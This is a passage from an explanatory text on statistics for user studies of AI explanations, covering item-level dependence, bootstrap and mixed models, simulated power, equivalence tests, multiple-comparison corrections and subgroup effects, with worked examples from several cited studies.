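Responses to the same item aren't independent either. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* gives the example of a brain region that responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". Researchers would like to conclude that the region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs, but they have tested only six words.

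Suppose a study uses 20 loan applications, and the benefit of an attribution varies from one application to another with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average benefit over those 20 then estimates the benefit for applications in general with a standard error of at least 3.4 points, even with a million participants. Adding participants only makes the estimate for those 20 applications more precise, so the researcher needs more applications to learn about others.

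Hase and Bansal accounted for both kinds of dependence with a bootstrap. A computer draws people at random from the data, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and does the same with the items. It then recalculates the gain from the selected people's responses to the selected items. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the estimate might change with different people and items. Allowing for both sources of variation is one reason their intervals were so wide, at roughly 8 to 13 points either side of the estimate.

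A mixed model does the same job with an equation. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains how such models can treat both participants and items as samples from larger populations. For a simulation study, the equation might be:

*log-odds of a correct prediction = baseline + person + item + (average benefit + item's extra benefit) × explanation*

Here *explanation* is 1 for people who saw an explanation and 0 for everyone else. The *person* and *item* terms account for differences in people's ability and items' difficulty. The *extra benefit* term allows the explanation to help more on some items than on others. Leaving this term out can make the average benefit look more certain than it is.

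Arora and colleagues divided participants into five cohorts with different test reviews, so their conclusions don't depend on just ten reviews. Their published equation has a term for the cohort but none for the participant or the review. If the analysis treated each response as a separate observation, its intervals are too narrow.

The simple formula for sample size doesn't cover designs like these, so Card and colleagues recommend simulating the study. The researcher assumes a real effect and realistic variation among people and among items, generates thousands of artificial datasets, and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction. This estimate would be too high if the researcher assumed that everyone was equally able.

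Card and colleagues analyzed the statistical power of studies in which people rate the quality of generated text. The most common design had three people rating 100 items. With typical variation, this design had adequate power to detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Ruling out a benefit

No test can show that an explanation has exactly zero effect. As *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, researchers can instead test whether any effect is too small to matter. They choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

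An equivalence test rules out differences beyond the margin in both directions. Lakens recommends running two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, which gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the 95% interval, which is stricter.

A non-inferiority test rules out only that one option is worse than another by more than the margin. It suits a researcher who wants to replace a long explanation with a shorter one without losing more than five points of accuracy. A researcher who wants to rule out a worthwhile benefit needs only the one-sided test against the upper end of the range.

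Here are four invented studies, each with a margin of five points:

| Estimated gain | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2.3 to 4.3 | No detectable gain, and a gain of five points is ruled out |
| 1 point | −5.6 to 7.6 | Inconclusive |
| 3 points | 1.4 to 4.6 | A real gain, but smaller than five points |
| 9 points | 4.1 to 13.9 | A real gain, which may be larger than five points |

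Both studies with a one-point gain would report "no significant difference", but only the narrow interval gives a reason to stop looking for a worthwhile benefit.

For Arora and colleagues' results, this approach is more informative than reporting "not significant". The 95% intervals for the five gains in simulation accuracy have upper ends between 3.1 and 8.8 points. If those intervals aren't too narrow, the study rules out a ten-point benefit for any of the explanations. It doesn't rule out a five-point benefit for the logistic regression's weights or for the student's weights, whose estimated gain was 3.4 points.

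Ruling out a benefit takes about as many people as detecting one. With a standard deviation of 17.3 points and a true effect of zero, a study needs about 148 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point gain. An equivalence test that also rules out a five-point loss needs about 205 per group.

How useful the conclusion is depends on the margin. In studies of back pain, researchers treat nine millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale as the smallest difference that matters, because patients who improve by about that much start to report feeling slightly better. Explanation research has no comparable standard, but researchers can ask how many extra correct predictions would justify the time it takes to read the explanations. Baer and colleagues chose a margin of ten percentage points, or two more errors in 20 predictions.

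When there is no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This at least makes the study's limits explicit, but it lets researchers use wide margins in small studies. With 20 people per group and the same standard deviation, the margin for an equivalence test would be about 16 points. Ruling out a benefit of that size would still leave a ten-point benefit possible, so it would be a poor reason to abandon the explanation.

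### One significant gain in twenty

Researchers who make many comparisons run the opposite risk of finding benefits that don't exist. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% even if no explanation has any effect. Hase and Bansal's 20 estimates overlap, so the exact figure doesn't apply to them.

Their two significant gains had p-values of .014 for LIME on tabular data and .032 for prototypes in the counterfactual test. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment for running many tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests the threshold is .0025, which neither gain meets. Counting only the five methods compared on the same kind of data or test raises the threshold to .01, but both gains still miss it.

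The gains may still be real, since the correction also makes real effects harder to detect. But small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. LIME's interval extended 8.8 points either side of the estimate, so only a gain of about 8.8 points or more would be significant. If LIME's true benefit were five points, any significant gain in such a study would overstate it by at least 75%.

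A replication would be more informative than a correction. If LIME has no effect, a new study that tests only LIME on tabular data has a one-in-40 chance of finding a significant gain. A larger study would also give a better estimate of any gain.

Baer and colleagues didn't correct for their five comparisons, because they regarded each as a separate question. They had registered all five in advance, so readers know that no others went unreported. The three significant differences had p-values of .006 or lower and would have passed the corrected threshold of .01 anyway.

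### A benefit that only some people get

If an explanation raises accuracy by 25 points for one person in five and does nothing for anyone else, the average gain is five points. A study with 50 people per group would miss this gain about six times in ten, and the researchers might conclude that the explanation doesn't work. An explanation could also help some people and mislead others, so that the average gain is zero.

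The distribution of scores can show differences between participants that the average does not, such as the two clusters of scores for Baer and colleagues' fully correct heatmaps. Researchers can choose a threshold in advance, such as 80%, and compare how many people reach it with and without explanations. The group without explanations is essential because some people would reach the threshold anyway.

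Knowing *who* benefits from explanations is more useful, but the researcher can't find out by reporting how well the highest scorers did, since some of them were just lucky. She should define the subgroups by something she measured beforehand, such as experience with statistics, and limit their number, because testing ten subgroups brings back the problem of multiple comparisons.

Subgroup comparisons also need many more people. If half the participants have experience with statistics, showing that an explanation helps them five points more than it helps the others takes roughly 590 people per group, about four times the 148 needed to show an average gain of five points.
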